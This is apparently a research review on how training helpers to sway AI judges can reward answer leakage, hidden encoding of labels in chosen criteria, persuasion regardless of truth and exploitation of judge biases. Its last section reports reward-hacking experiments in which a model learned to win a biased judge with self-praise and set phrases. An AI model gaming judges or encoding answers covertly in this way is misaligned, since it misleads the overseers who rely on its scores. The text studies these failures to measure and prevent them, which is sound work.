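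One way to misuse advice is *correlation neglect*, treating a recommendation as fresh evidence when it rests on evidence the judge already has. Suppose a well-calibrated judge reads two answers and gives A log-odds of +1 of being right, a probability of 0.73. The helper repeats the judge's own reason in other words, and the judge counts it again and moves to +2, or 0.88. A is right in 73% of such cases, so 73% of these repetitions get the label "helpful". But the judge does worse by the proper score. The average log-probability it gives the right answer falls by 0.08, because it's now overconfident in the other 27% of cases.

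The value of help also depends on what else the judge knows. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects 0.1% of people, with a doctor and an AI system that each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. Two flags based on independent evidence raise it to 83.1%. If the AI system had only the same X-ray to go on as the doctor, its flag might add almost nothing. An effect label measured on one judge therefore may not hold for another.

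### Sixteen empty rubrics

C2's helper writes its 16 candidate rubrics without seeing the label, but the selection uses the label, and the losing rubrics are left out of the average. Suppose none of the 16 contains any information, and each shifts the judge's log-odds for the label by independent random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. University of Washington's *Expected values of normal order statistics* gives the average largest draw as 0.56 for two draws, 1.42 for eight and 1.70 for fourteen. For sixteen it is about 1.77, which would move an undecided judge to about 85% for the label.

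The worst of the 16 empty rubrics takes the same judge down to about 15%. Together, the best and worst look like an ideal training pair, with one rubric that helps the judge and one that misleads it, even though neither contains any information. Such pairs are easy to get, because the chance that all 16 empty rubrics push an undecided judge the same way is 1 in 32,768. Even for a judge that starts at 88% for the label, noise alone would produce a "misleading" rubric on 31% of questions with 16 draws, and on 89% with the 96 draws that C2 allows after resampling. So finding complete pairs for more than nine in ten questions, as C2 did, isn't evidence that the rubrics contained anything.

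The standard deviation of 1 is invented, and the true figure may be lower. At 0.5, the best of 16 would move an undecided judge to only about 71%. Kawabata and Sugawara found that most single rubrics barely moved the judge, although they tested a trained judge on different questions from those used to build the pairs.

Selection can also encode the label in a text even if the writer never knew the label. Choosing one of 16 options can carry up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and a label with two values needs only 1. Suppose half the rubrics begin with "Check" and half with "Consider". Someone who keeps a "Check" rubric when A is the labelled answer and a "Consider" rubric when B is would record nearly every label in the first word, without changing any criteria.

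*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) trains a model partly on reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the answer. To correct for this, the objective takes the average log-probability of the answer and subtracts the divergence between what the model writes after seeing the answer and what it would write without seeing it. The result is a lower bound on how well the model would do without the answer.

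We can apply that bound to the 16 rubrics. The usual formula for the divergence caused by keeping the best of n samples is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for n = 16. An undecided judge can gain at most log 2 = 0.69 on a question with two answers, so the 1.84 deducted for divergence exceeds any possible gain, and the bound does not guarantee any improvement. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can greatly overestimate the divergence when a model has few distinct outputs. If there are only two, each equally likely, the divergence is at most 0.69. C2's selection step deducts nothing for divergence.

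### Which features survive training?

A rubric that helps only by luck does little damage on its own, because training combines thousands of pairs. A phrase that happened to help on a question about common divisors will be irrelevant or harmful on the next one. Only features that recur across questions and move the evaluator's verdict toward the label more often than away from it can change how the helper writes.

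Even a modest recurring effect shows up clearly. Suppose 8 of the 16 rubrics share a feature that shifts the judge by 0.5 toward the label, with the same noise as before. The winning rubric then has the feature about 72% of the time and the losing one about 28%. A feature with no effect would appear in half of the winning rubrics and half of the losing ones, and over 5,000 pairs chance would rarely change those shares by more than one or two percentage points. Forceful wording cancels out of C2's pairs, but it would not cancel out for a helper that only imitates winners, which may partly explain why C2 did worse without misleading rubrics.

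The trained helper has no label when it is in use, so any feature it has learned must predict the label from the question and the answers. Good reasons do this, but so do surface cues that happen to correlate with labels. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe two ways that direct preference optimisation picks up such cues, giving verbosity and sycophancy as examples. Either the preferred response has more of the cue on average, or the cue is correlated with real quality and so has some of the same predictive power. Both are properties of the population that the data come from, so collecting more pairs from it doesn't remove them. Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of responses with the same substance but different amounts of the cue, and to pick the "winner" at random. Their mathematics assumes a simplified model in which features add up linearly,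 but the method also reduced reliance on the cues when they tested it on language models.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) shows that such a cue can look like a legitimate criterion. The researchers planted a token that predicted the labels and added a criterion that tracked the token but was worded to disguise this. The criterion had an AUC of 0.70, meaning that it scored a preferred item above a non-preferred one 70% of the time. Among items with the same token status, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The AUCs of two real quality criteria barely changed under the same test, one staying at 0.59 and the other going from 0.62 to 0.63. But ordinary nuisance criteria were harder to catch than the planted one, and the statistical checks flagged only 6 of 68.

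Often a cue is partly good and partly bad. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet one family of writers produced answers 2.3 times as long as another's and scored about the same (0.868 against 0.875). Within a question, the longer answer usually covered more of what the rubric asked for, so length was a proxy for completeness. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), about 66% of human annotators' advantage over chance in picking the better output was associated with length. The researchers had built the outputs to differ in quality, and the better ones also tended to be longer, so we can't tell from the data how much of that association was bias. A helper trained on such verdicts could learn to demand either completeness or length, and it would receive much the same effect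 labels for either.

### Why the share of right answers matters

When a judge accepts or rejects single answers, one verdict may be right more often than the other, which is another recurring feature to exploit. Suppose persuasive explanations raise a judge's acceptance of right answers from 70% to 85% and of wrong ones from 30% to 49.5%. As with the persuaded judge in the opening section, only the decision criterion moves, and d' stays at 1.05. The effect on accuracy depends on the mix of right and wrong answers.

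| Share of answers that are right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 78.1% |
| 50% | 70% | 67.8% |

The same explanations, with the same effect on the judge, look like a clear success on one dataset and a small failure on the other. They break even when 56.5% of the answers are right. The rates in this example are invented, and the rise in false acceptances is larger than the effect Cai and colleagues measured, where plain explanations of wrong answers reduced rejections by 12.7 points on average.

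The gain to 78.1% is real in one sense, because a judge *should* accept more readily when most answers are right. But telling the judge that 80% of the answers are right would have achieved as much without any explanations. Effect labels hide the difference between an informative explanation and a general push to accept, because on that dataset any text that moves the judge toward "accept" is labelled "helpful" four times in five.

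Pairwise data in random order avoids this because neither position wins more often. The helper can still learn to favour one side in other ways, which depend on what it knows and what it has to write. This table gives the main failure in each case.

| | Helper argues for a side | Helper states neutral criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper knows the label** | It hands over the answer, and the judge learns to obey | It picks criteria to fit the labelled answer, including accidental differences |
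| **Helper does not know the label** | It argues for its own guess, and the judge adopts its mistakes | It shares a taste with the judge for cues that went with labels in training |

Support Vector Rubrics belongs in the top right, because its helper is given the winning answer. Rubric-ARM belongs in the bottom right. C2 is harder to place, because its helper sometimes writes the winner into the rubric, as in the one about soap bubbles, and its training pairs were selected using the label.

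### How to persuade a rational judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a judge can end up serving a persuader's aims even if the judge makes no reasoning errors and knows exactly what the persuader is doing.

In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and values both equally. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. The prosecutor can choose what kind of investigation to run but must report its result honestly.

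A perfect investigation would produce convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can raise that to 60% with a less accurate investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is therefore guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when indifferent). The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, and the judge acquits them.

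The judge now convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty, and is right no more often than before. Acquitting everyone was right in 70 cases out of 100. The new verdicts are also right in 70, because the judge convicts all 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 of the 70 innocent ones.

The prosecutor's investigation reduces the judge's uncertainty by 0.28 bits per case, almost the same as the helper that was right 80% of the time. That helper raised an undecided judge's accuracy from 50% to 80%, but the prosecutor's evidence doesn't raise accuracy at all. If a self-interested party has chosen where the uncertainty remains, evidence can improve a judge's probabilities without improving any decision based on them. Effect labels would still count 70% of the results as "helpful", because the judge's belief moves toward the truth for the 30 guilty defendants and for the 40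 who are cleared.

A rational judge's beliefs after the evidence must average out to the belief before it, a condition Kamenica and Gentzkow call "Bayes plausibility". In the prosecutor example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor changes how often belief crosses the threshold for conviction but not the average belief. If a judge's confidence is accurate on average, and explanations then raise its average confidence across a fixed set of answers, the judge is not updating correctly. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes "signalling", which carries information about the facts, from "framing", which may move belief in ways that Bayes' rule would not. Praise for the "care and clarity" of Answer A is framing in this sense.

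The honesty requirement also matters. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence*, an essay on the website LessWrong, describes a clever arguer who says only true things but chooses which ones to mention. With enough facts to choose from, the arguer can lead anyone who takes each one at face value to any conclusion. A judge can correct for this selection only if it knows how the evidence was chosen, which is hard when rubrics are sorted by a label the judge can't see.

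Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a sender much like the prosecutor. The sender, a language model, argued for a claim to another model, and its reward depended on how far the receiver ended up supporting the claim, whether or not the claim was true. Reinforcement learning made even a three-billion-parameter model about as persuasive as much larger ones, and the skill carried over to receivers it had not trained against. C2's rule has one important difference, which is that its target is the labelled answer instead of a fixed claim, and without that link to the label it would reward persuasion.

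### Scoring practices instead of single cases

In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed judging social practices by their "veritistic value", meaning their tendency to move people toward true beliefs. His article *Social Epistemology* (1999), drawn from the book, gives the example of someone whose degree of belief in a proposition rises from 0.40 to 0.80. This change is a gain if the proposition is true and a loss if it is false.

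Goldman's standard resembles the effect label, with truth in place of the dataset's label, but it applies to the average effect of a practice. The practice here would be something like "show the judge whatever this helper writes". Among the 16 empty rubrics, the winner raises an undecided judge's probability for the right answer from 0.50 to about 0.85, so it would be labelled helpful on that single case. Showing the judge one of the 16 at random does not change that probability on average. Nobody will pick the winner when the judge is in use, so the average effect is the one that applies.

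Goldman and Moshe Shaked also proved that evidence has positive veritistic value for a person who updates by Bayes' rule and knows how likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true and how likely if it is false. Such a person can expect to move closer to the truth. For example, a medical test might be positive for 80% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it. If a doctor starts with a belief of 0.40 that a patient has the disease, that belief will average 0.61 after the test if the patient has it and 0.26 if not. Either way, the belief moves toward the truth on average, and the starting belief doesn't have to be accurate. Goldman admits that matching one's own likelihoods to the real ones isn't easy. A judge reading a fluent explanation rarely knows how often such explanations accompany wrong answers.

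Veritistic value would be a risky training reward without adjustment. It counts degrees of belief directly, so a helper that is right 60% of the time would score best by making the judge completely certain. Log-odds have the same fault. Veritistic value works better as a standard for comparing practices than as something to maximise.

### When the label is wrong

Goldman's standard also depends on truth, whereas an effect label depends on which answer the dataset marks as correct. Suppose the dataset marks a wrong answer as correct on 10% of questions, and a helper always gets the judge to choose the marked answer. All of the help is then labelled "helpful", but the judge is wrong on 10% of the questions. If the judge was right on 92% unaided, the help has lowered its true accuracy to 90% while raising its measured accuracy to 100%.

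How much labelling errors damage training depends on whether they are random or systematic. Random errors can't be predicted from the question or the answers, so a helper that doesn't see the label can do no better than track the truth. It will match 90% of the labels, and training will still push it in generally the right direction. Systematic errors are worse because a helper can learn them. If the 10% are all questions where annotators chose a longer wrong answer, a helper that learns to favour length on such questions can match every label and score higher than one that tracks the truth. More data from the same annotators would only teach it the mistake more reliably.

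Measuring the information in an explanation more carefully doesn't remove the problem. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) propose *REV*, a method that scores how much new support an explanation adds for a label, but they warn that an explanation of a wrong label can still score well.

For preference data, it may be unclear what truth the label could miss. Goldman replies to people who regard facts as social constructions that people invented the category of manslaughter, but once the law defines it, whether a particular act was manslaughter has a true or false answer. Likewise, once somebody specifies that a good reply must ask for a missing interest rate, whether a reply does so is a fact that an annotator can get wrong. If the dataset records only which reply somebody liked, a verdict that moves toward the label moves toward a correct prediction of that person's taste. The effect label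 does not measure whether the preferred reply was better.

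## How does the answer leak into the help, and can the leak be measured?

Even when a dataset marks the right answer, help can earn the tag "helpful" by giving that answer away. Researchers who study explanations of AI decisions ran into this problem years before C2, because their standard score has nearly the same form as the verdict shift. *Simulatability* is how much better an observer predicts a model's output with an explanation than without one:

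simulatability = accuracy with the input and the explanation − accuracy with the input alone

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) uses a variant in which the observer predicts the dataset's correct answer instead of the model's output. It is the same as the average verdict shift, except that it counts right and wrong verdicts instead of measuring probabilities.

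No explanation can beat "The answer is B" on this score. If a trusting observer is right 55% of the time unaided, that sentence raises its accuracy to 100%, and the best explanation can only tie. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, measured the effect on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human-written rationale is that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. Such rationales raised a small evaluator's accuracy by 13.8 points on average, while "The answer is True" (or "False", where that was correct) raised it by 40.6 points.

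### How often do ordinary explanations leak?

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) count an explanation as leaking if an observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. Their observer was T5, a small language model. Human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a set of explanations for commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Both tasks had three possible answers, so blind guessing would produce a rate of only about a third.

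Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran a similar test on people in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022). Annotators saw a rationale and five options but no question, and could reply "cannot tell". They picked the right answer for 43% of rationales from a later version of CoS-E, and for 78% of those from ECQA, a more carefully written set for the same kind of question. One of the researchers then sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales by whether they leaked the answer and whether they added background knowledge.

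| | Adds background knowledge | Adds none |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaks the answer** | 6.7% | 44.8% |
| **Does not leak it** | 4.8% | 43.7% |

The rationales in the largest group give the answer away and add nothing. For a question about where to find a cheap book, one rationale is "discount shop retail shop", and the correct option is "discount store". But an explanation can leak the answer and still be useful. For a question about where in Spanish-speaking North America to get a great cup of coffee, the rationale is that Mexico is among the largest coffee producers. Anyone can guess the answer from that sentence, but it also gives the reason for the answer.

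Asking people to rate the explanations would not solve the problem. Hase and colleagues collected ratings on a five-point scale and found that the best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could guess the answer from the explanation alone. Explanations that let T5 guess the answer scored 0.14 points higher on the commonsense questions and 0.19 points higher on the sentence pairs.

### Scoring leaking and non-leaking cases separately

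The remedy that Hase and colleagues proposed, leakage-adjusted simulatability or LAS, sorts the explanations into two groups before averaging. For each case i, the gain is +1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Then

LAS₀ = average gain over the explanations that do not leak

LAS₁ = average gain over those that do

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

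Suppose 90 explanations out of 100 leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. Plain simulatability is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 10 = 26 points. LAS is (30 − 10)/2 = 10 points, because it gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight.

Human explanations had a LAS of 14.7 points on the commonsense questions and 4.3 on the sentence pairs. Hase and colleagues also compared models given the answer they were explaining with models given only the question. On the sentence pairs, one type of model scored 4.3 when it was given the answer and −15.8 when it wasn't, because its non-leaking explanations misled the observer. The observer predicted 99.97% of outputs correctly with explanations from the version given the answer and 98.4% with human explanations, even though the two had almost the same LAS.

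LAS limits how much leaks can add to the score, but an explanation that only states the answer still raises the score by raising the leaking group's average. The two groups count equally, so if 97% of explanations leak, half the score depends on the remaining 3%. If all of them leak, the score is undefined. The sorting is also unreliable. When three of the researchers took the observer's place for 600 cases, they could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking.

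They also tried to train leakage out, by rewarding an explanation for helping an observer who had the question and penalising it for helping one who didn't:

reward = α log p(output | question, explanation) − (1 − α) log p(output | explanation)

For one model on the commonsense questions, this lowered the share of leaking explanations from 85.6% to 75.2%. Its LAS rose by about four points, but the increase was not statistically significant.

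### Subtracting a restatement of the answer

REV, the score from Chen and colleagues, starts from the observation that a leaking explanation often just merges the question with its answer. Their example is a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator". A program turns the two into a *vacuous rationale*, b: "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." REV is the support that the real rationale r adds for the answer y beyond this sentence:

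REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

REV trains one evaluator, g, to predict answers from the rationale and a vacuous rationale, b, and another, g′, to predict them from b alone. A rationale that only repeats the answer should score about zero, because b already contains the answer. Chen and colleagues found that on ECQA, vacuous rationales scored low on REV but high on LAS and plain simulatability.

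The weak point is that b contains the answer, so a good rationale may add little. In the question about riding a horse, to use invented probabilities, an evaluator that reads only the question gives "True" a probability of 0.45. One that reads "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" gives it 0.97, and adding the three facts raises this to 0.98. The facts therefore score log(0.98/0.97) = 0.01. If the text also ends with "The answer is True", the probability may reach 0.99, in which case the leak doubles the score to 0.02.

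Jiang and colleagues found this failure in practice. On StrategyQA, REV gave the human-written facts an average of −0.038 and the bare answer 0.147. On ECQA it ranked the two correctly, with 0.284 for the human rationales and −0.010 for the bare answer. They say REV did better on ECQA because the answers there differ from question to question, so an evaluator that hasn't seen the options can't determine the label from the text alone.

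### Teaching the evaluator to ignore the leak

RORA, their own method, leaves the rationale as it is and changes what the evaluator can learn from it. It has three stages.

1. A very small model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. Jiang and colleagues then calculate how much each word contributed to its predictions, and mark the words above a threshold as leaks. They want a weak model here because it should be unable to follow reasoning and so has to rely on shortcuts.
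2. Another model rewrites the marked words once for each possible label. In the horse example, one copy of the rationale ends with "The answer is True" and another with "The answer is False", but both keep the three facts and both still have "True" as their correct label.
3. The evaluator trains on all the copies, with a penalty unless the same predictor works best on each of them (a technique called *invariant risk minimisation*). The last sentence is now useless for predicting the label, so the evaluator has to use the facts.

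The score compares this evaluator with one that never sees a rationale:

RORA = average of log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x)

If the evaluator gives "True" a probability of 0.80 after reading the facts and 0.45 without them, the facts score log(0.80/0.45) = 0.58, whether or not the leaking sentence follows them. That sentence alone would score about zero. LAS would instead give all three texts a gain of 1, because each changes a wrong prediction into a right one.

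Jiang and colleagues scored these kinds of text on StrategyQA with all four methods. The scales differ, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Text shown to the evaluator | Plain simulatability | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.138 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Facts, then the answer | 0.406 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question restated as a statement | 0.376 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
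| The answer alone | 0.406 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA ranks the two texts containing facts highest and gives them nearly equal scores. When the researchers removed all three stages and measured only the gain in log-probability, the facts scored 0.121 and the bare answer scored 0.673, close to the 0.69 gained when an undecided judge becomes certain. RORA's scores for individual rationales also correlated better with human judgements, at 0.36 against 0.05 for REV, although 0.36 is still modest.

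In practice, RORA treats as leakage whatever a very small model can exploit, so it may penalize a simple, good reason and miss a leak that takes some reading comprehension. The scores also depend on the settings. Restatements scored close to zero only after the researchers lowered the threshold for marking words, and making the penalty too strong pushed every score toward zero. Human-written facts scored 0.381 with a larger evaluator instead of 0.115, so each score applies to a rationale and an evaluator together. RORA also doesn't check whether a rationale is true.

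### Leaks that no word states

All of these methods look for the answer in the text, but the choice of what to show can also reveal it. This happens by accident in ECQA, where Sun and colleagues noticed that every rationale explains the correct option before the others. A model can find the answer by checking which option comes first, so they had to shuffle the sentences.

Training can produce such a code without anyone intending it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined L2X, a method that explains a classification by selecting the most important parts of the input. A *selector* receives a whole image of a handwritten digit and picks some pixels, and a *predictor*, trained together with the selector, has to name the digit from those pixels. When the selector could pick only one of the 784 pixels, the predictor was still right 96.0% of the time.

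One pixel can't show which digit somebody wrote. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, much as two card players might agree that touching the left ear means hearts. The 784 possible positions are more than enough to encode ten digits. Jethani and colleagues prove that when this kind of training penalises longer selections, it selects at most one feature at its optimum, provided that the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels.

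To expose the code, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on randomly chosen pixels, so it learned what pixels normally reveal about digits but could not learn the selector's code. Its accuracy on L2X's pixels was 11.4%, barely better than guessing. When they trained a new selector against a predictor that had learned from random pixels, EVAL-X's accuracy on the new selector's pixels was 86.7%. Retraining an evaluator on the selector's own choices, another common test, would not have exposed the code, because the new evaluator would have learned it.

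Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a general definition. An explanation consists of the features it selects and their values. It is *encoding* if the selection gives information about the label that the values don't. In their example, an explanation for a diagnosis shows the patient's height whenever pneumonia is likely and hair colour whenever a cold is likely. Neither feature has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who knows the pattern can infer the diagnosis from which feature is shown.

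Encoding can also look reasonable. Suppose a film review says that the film was "not great" and that the writer's day was "terrible". An explanation produced from the whole review might cite "terrible" as evidence that the review is negative, because it is the stronger sign of displeasure. The conclusion is correct and the word does appear in the review, but it describes the writer's day rather than the film.

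Encoding is hard to penalise because an explanation that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't. Suppose a, b and c are coin flips. If c is 1, the label matches a 90% of the time, and if c is 0, it matches b 90% of the time. An explanation that shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 is encoding, because the choice between them reveals c. The value shown matches the label 90% of the time, but someone who saw only the value of a, without knowing why it was shown, should expect a match 70% of the time. EVAL-X gives this explanation a score of 0.9 × log 0.70 + 0.1 × log 0.30 = −0.44. An explanation that always shows a encodes nothing and scores −0.61, and one that always shows c scores −0.69.

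Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible explanation under EVAL-X never encodes if its length is unlimited. Under a length limit, as here, an encoding explanation can beat an honest one. They therefore propose a score, STRIPE-X, that directly measures the dependence between the selection and the label. Using it, they also found encoding in explanations that a language model had written for the sentiment of film reviews.

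Rubrics are selections of this kind, because the helper chooses which criteria to mention. If it lists brevity whenever it prefers the shorter answer and thoroughness whenever it prefers the longer one, each criterion is defensible, but the choice reveals which answer it prefers. Rubric-ARM trains both models on a shared reward, the arrangement that produced L2X's code, but its helper never sees the answers and so can't pass on a verdict about them. C2's helper does see them, and the selection of its training pairs can itself encode the label, as the case of the sixteen empty rubrics showed.

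### A teacher that already knows the solution

Some recent methods give the helper the answer on purpose and try to stop it from passing the answer on. In Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, a *teacher* model receives a problem together with its solution and writes an explanation. A *student* model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the teacher's reward depends on the probabilities that the student gives to the words of the solution:

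reward = r_SS − λ r_KL

r_SS = average log π_s(solution) + α × minimum log π_s(solution)

r_KL = average divergence + α × maximum divergence

The average and minimum in r_SS are taken over the tokens of the solution, and those in r_KL over the tokens of the explanation. The divergence compares the teacher's next-token probabilities, given the problem and the solution, with the student's, given only the problem and the explanation so far. It is large wherever the teacher writes tokens to which the student assigns low probability.

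Without the penalty r_KL, the best explanation would be a copy of the solution. In the arithmetic question from the opening section, the smallest sum is 72. If the teacher opens with "72" and the student would have given that token a probability of 0.01, the divergence at that token is about log(1/0.01) = 4.6. If the teacher first lists both pairs of factors and works out both sums, the student might give "72" a probability of 0.95, and the divergence is only 0.05. So the teacher can state the answer with little penalty once its explanation has made the answer likely to the student. The maximum matters because one divergence of 4.6 in an explanation of 500 tokens adds less than 0.01 to the average.

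However, the penalty measures whether the student finds a step likely, not whether the step is valid. If the dataset had marked 120 as the solution, the teacher could write that ab = 14, take a = 1 and b = 14, and add 8 and 112. A weak student might well have written all of those steps, since overlooking 2 × 7 is an easy mistake, so the explanation would lead the student to 120 with little penalty from r_KL. The rule blocks abrupt leaks, but it could let through a smooth argument for a wrong answer, especially one built on errors the student tends to make.

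Small choices of wording also add little divergence. If "check" and "consider" are equally likely under the student, a teacher that always picks one of them in a given situation has a divergence of log 2 = 0.69 at that token and can transmit one bit. This is less dangerous than in L2X, because the reward trains only the teacher, so the student can't learn a code along with it. The teacher could still learn to use phrases that already make the student more confident.

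The main evidence that the explanations teach something comes from tests in which students don't see them. Cetin and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter teacher, had it explain about 17,000 math and coding problems, and trained new students on the results. A student of the same size averaged 49.5% on three benchmarks, up from 39.2% before training. Training on polished reasoning from a much larger model gave 46.6%. As with HATCH, such tests make it unlikely that the students only copied answers, but they don't show whether a particular high-scoring explanation was sound.

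### Auditing hints for leaks

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough set of leakage checks. A small model looks at an image and a multiple-choice question and writes a short hint for a larger model, the *target*, which then answers. The small model doesn't have the correct answer when it writes the hint, but it learned from hints written by a model that did, so its training could have taught it to leak answers.

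To build those training hints, Hou and colleagues used a *proposer* that saw the correct answer and the target's mistake, and drafted a hint to correct it. An *editor* then removed direct leaks and expressions of certainty, and required at least one item asking the target to distinguish between two plausible alternatives. If the target now answered correctly, the hint went into the training data. The small model first learned to imitate these hints, then trained on rewards that labelled each hint by its effect on the target's verdict: +1 for repairing an error, 0 for preserving a correct answer, −0.5 for leaving an error in place and −1 for spoiling a correct answer.

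On the main benchmark, the hints raised the accuracy of three targets by 3.8 to 7.7 points. The audit had three parts.

- *Can anyone read the answer from the text?* The researchers inspected 100 random hints and found none that revealed or implied the answer. Models that saw the hint and the options, but neither the question nor the image, guessed no better than models that saw the options alone.
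- *Does the hint work without the image?* Targets that had the question, the options and the hint but no image scored 24 to 44 points lower than those that also had the image.
- *Does the hint pass on the small model's own opinion?* On questions that the small model got wrong by itself, the targets chose its wrong answer no more often with the hint than without it.

Finding no leaks in 100 hints is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 3%, and the inspectors could catch only leaks that a person would notice. The third check is more valuable because it covers cases where the helper was wrong, and in those cases a persuasive helper would have pulled the target toward its errors.

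Hou and colleagues also replaced the hint with a bare answer, a comparison that C2 lacks. They trained a model of the same size on the same data to answer the questions, and gave the targets its answer and confidence.

| Target | No help | Small model's answer | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 78.3% | 75.0% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.9% | 86.1% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 84.4% | 85.1% | 88.1% |

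The two right-hand columns should look alike if the hints only passed on the small model's answer in disguise. A hint written for a different image left all three targets at or below their unaided accuracy. So the gain depends on what the hint draws attention to in the image. These results give good reason to think that a reward based on verdicts can produce help that works by pointing to evidence, at least when an editor has screened the examples that the helper starts from.

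### Good reasons also give the answer away

A test that tries to recover the answer from the help is inherently limited, because good help makes the answer easier to guess. The sentence about Mexican coffee and any complete proof both fail such a test.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show how gradual the change from hint to answer can be. They gave models the first part of a worked solution, after rewording it so that the final answer never appeared, and varied how much of it the models saw. Accuracy changed little until most of the solution was visible, then climbed smoothly. A search for the answer in the text would have found nothing at any point on that curve. Near the end of it, the model has hardly anything left to do, and there is no natural point at which the reasons stop and the leak begins.

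A test on the text of the help alone estimates I(Y;M), the information that the help M carries by itself about the label Y. The help's value to a judge who also has the question and answers X is I(Y;M|X). If the judge of the arithmetic question can trust the helper, both quantities are as high as possible for "Answer A is correct" and for a full derivation that ends by choosing Answer A, so no formula that uses only these quantities can distinguish the two kinds of help. RORA distinguishes them only by also assuming that shortcuts are easy for a small model to learn and reasons are not.

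The test can also make the opposite error. A rubric for the same arithmetic question might consist only of "Prefer the answer that gives the smaller number." If the order of the answers is random, a model that sees only this rubric can't tell whether A or B is correct, so the rubric passes the test. Once the judge sees the two answers, 72 and 120, the rubric leads the judge to choose 72 without giving any reason to believe that 72 is attainable. The instruction to list every pair that multiplies to 14 behaves the same way, since it gives no information about A or B by itself but determines the choice once the judge applies it.

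These two rubrics would have different effects if the helper were wrong. A judge that lists the pairs will find that 2 × 7 works, whatever the helper believed. Under the other rubric, the judge would accept 40 just as readily if one of the answers had claimed it, even though no pair that meets the conditions adds up to 40.

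## What happens when a model is trained to win a judge's approval?

A judge that accepts 40 because it is the smaller number will make a few mistakes on ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning makes this kind of weakness matter more, because the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for a response y to a prompt x as a sum:

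judge's score = r_true(x, y) + B(y) + ε

Here r_true is how well the response does the task, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases (toward length or flattery, for example), and ε is noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average bias term rises during training while average true quality stays level or falls:

d/dt E[B] > 0, while d/dt E[r_true] ≤ 0

The model's updates depend only on the judge's total score, so a point from bias counts as much as a point from quality, and training favors whichever is easier to gain. On a problem the model can't solve, it can raise its score only through the judge's bias. An automatic checker fails every attempt at such a problem, which gives GRPO no training signal, so HATCH adds hints. A judge still gives these wrong attempts different scores. The differences come mostly from bias and noise, and only the noise averages out over many problems.

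Normally nobody can observe r_true and B separately, so Wang, Hao and colleagues built CHERRL, a test environment where they add a bias themselves. A language model scores each response against a rubric, and the response gets a bonus of 0.5 if it contains a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B this way on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and medical conversations (HealthBench), using four features on each. Six of the eight runs ended in hacking.

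| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step where hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

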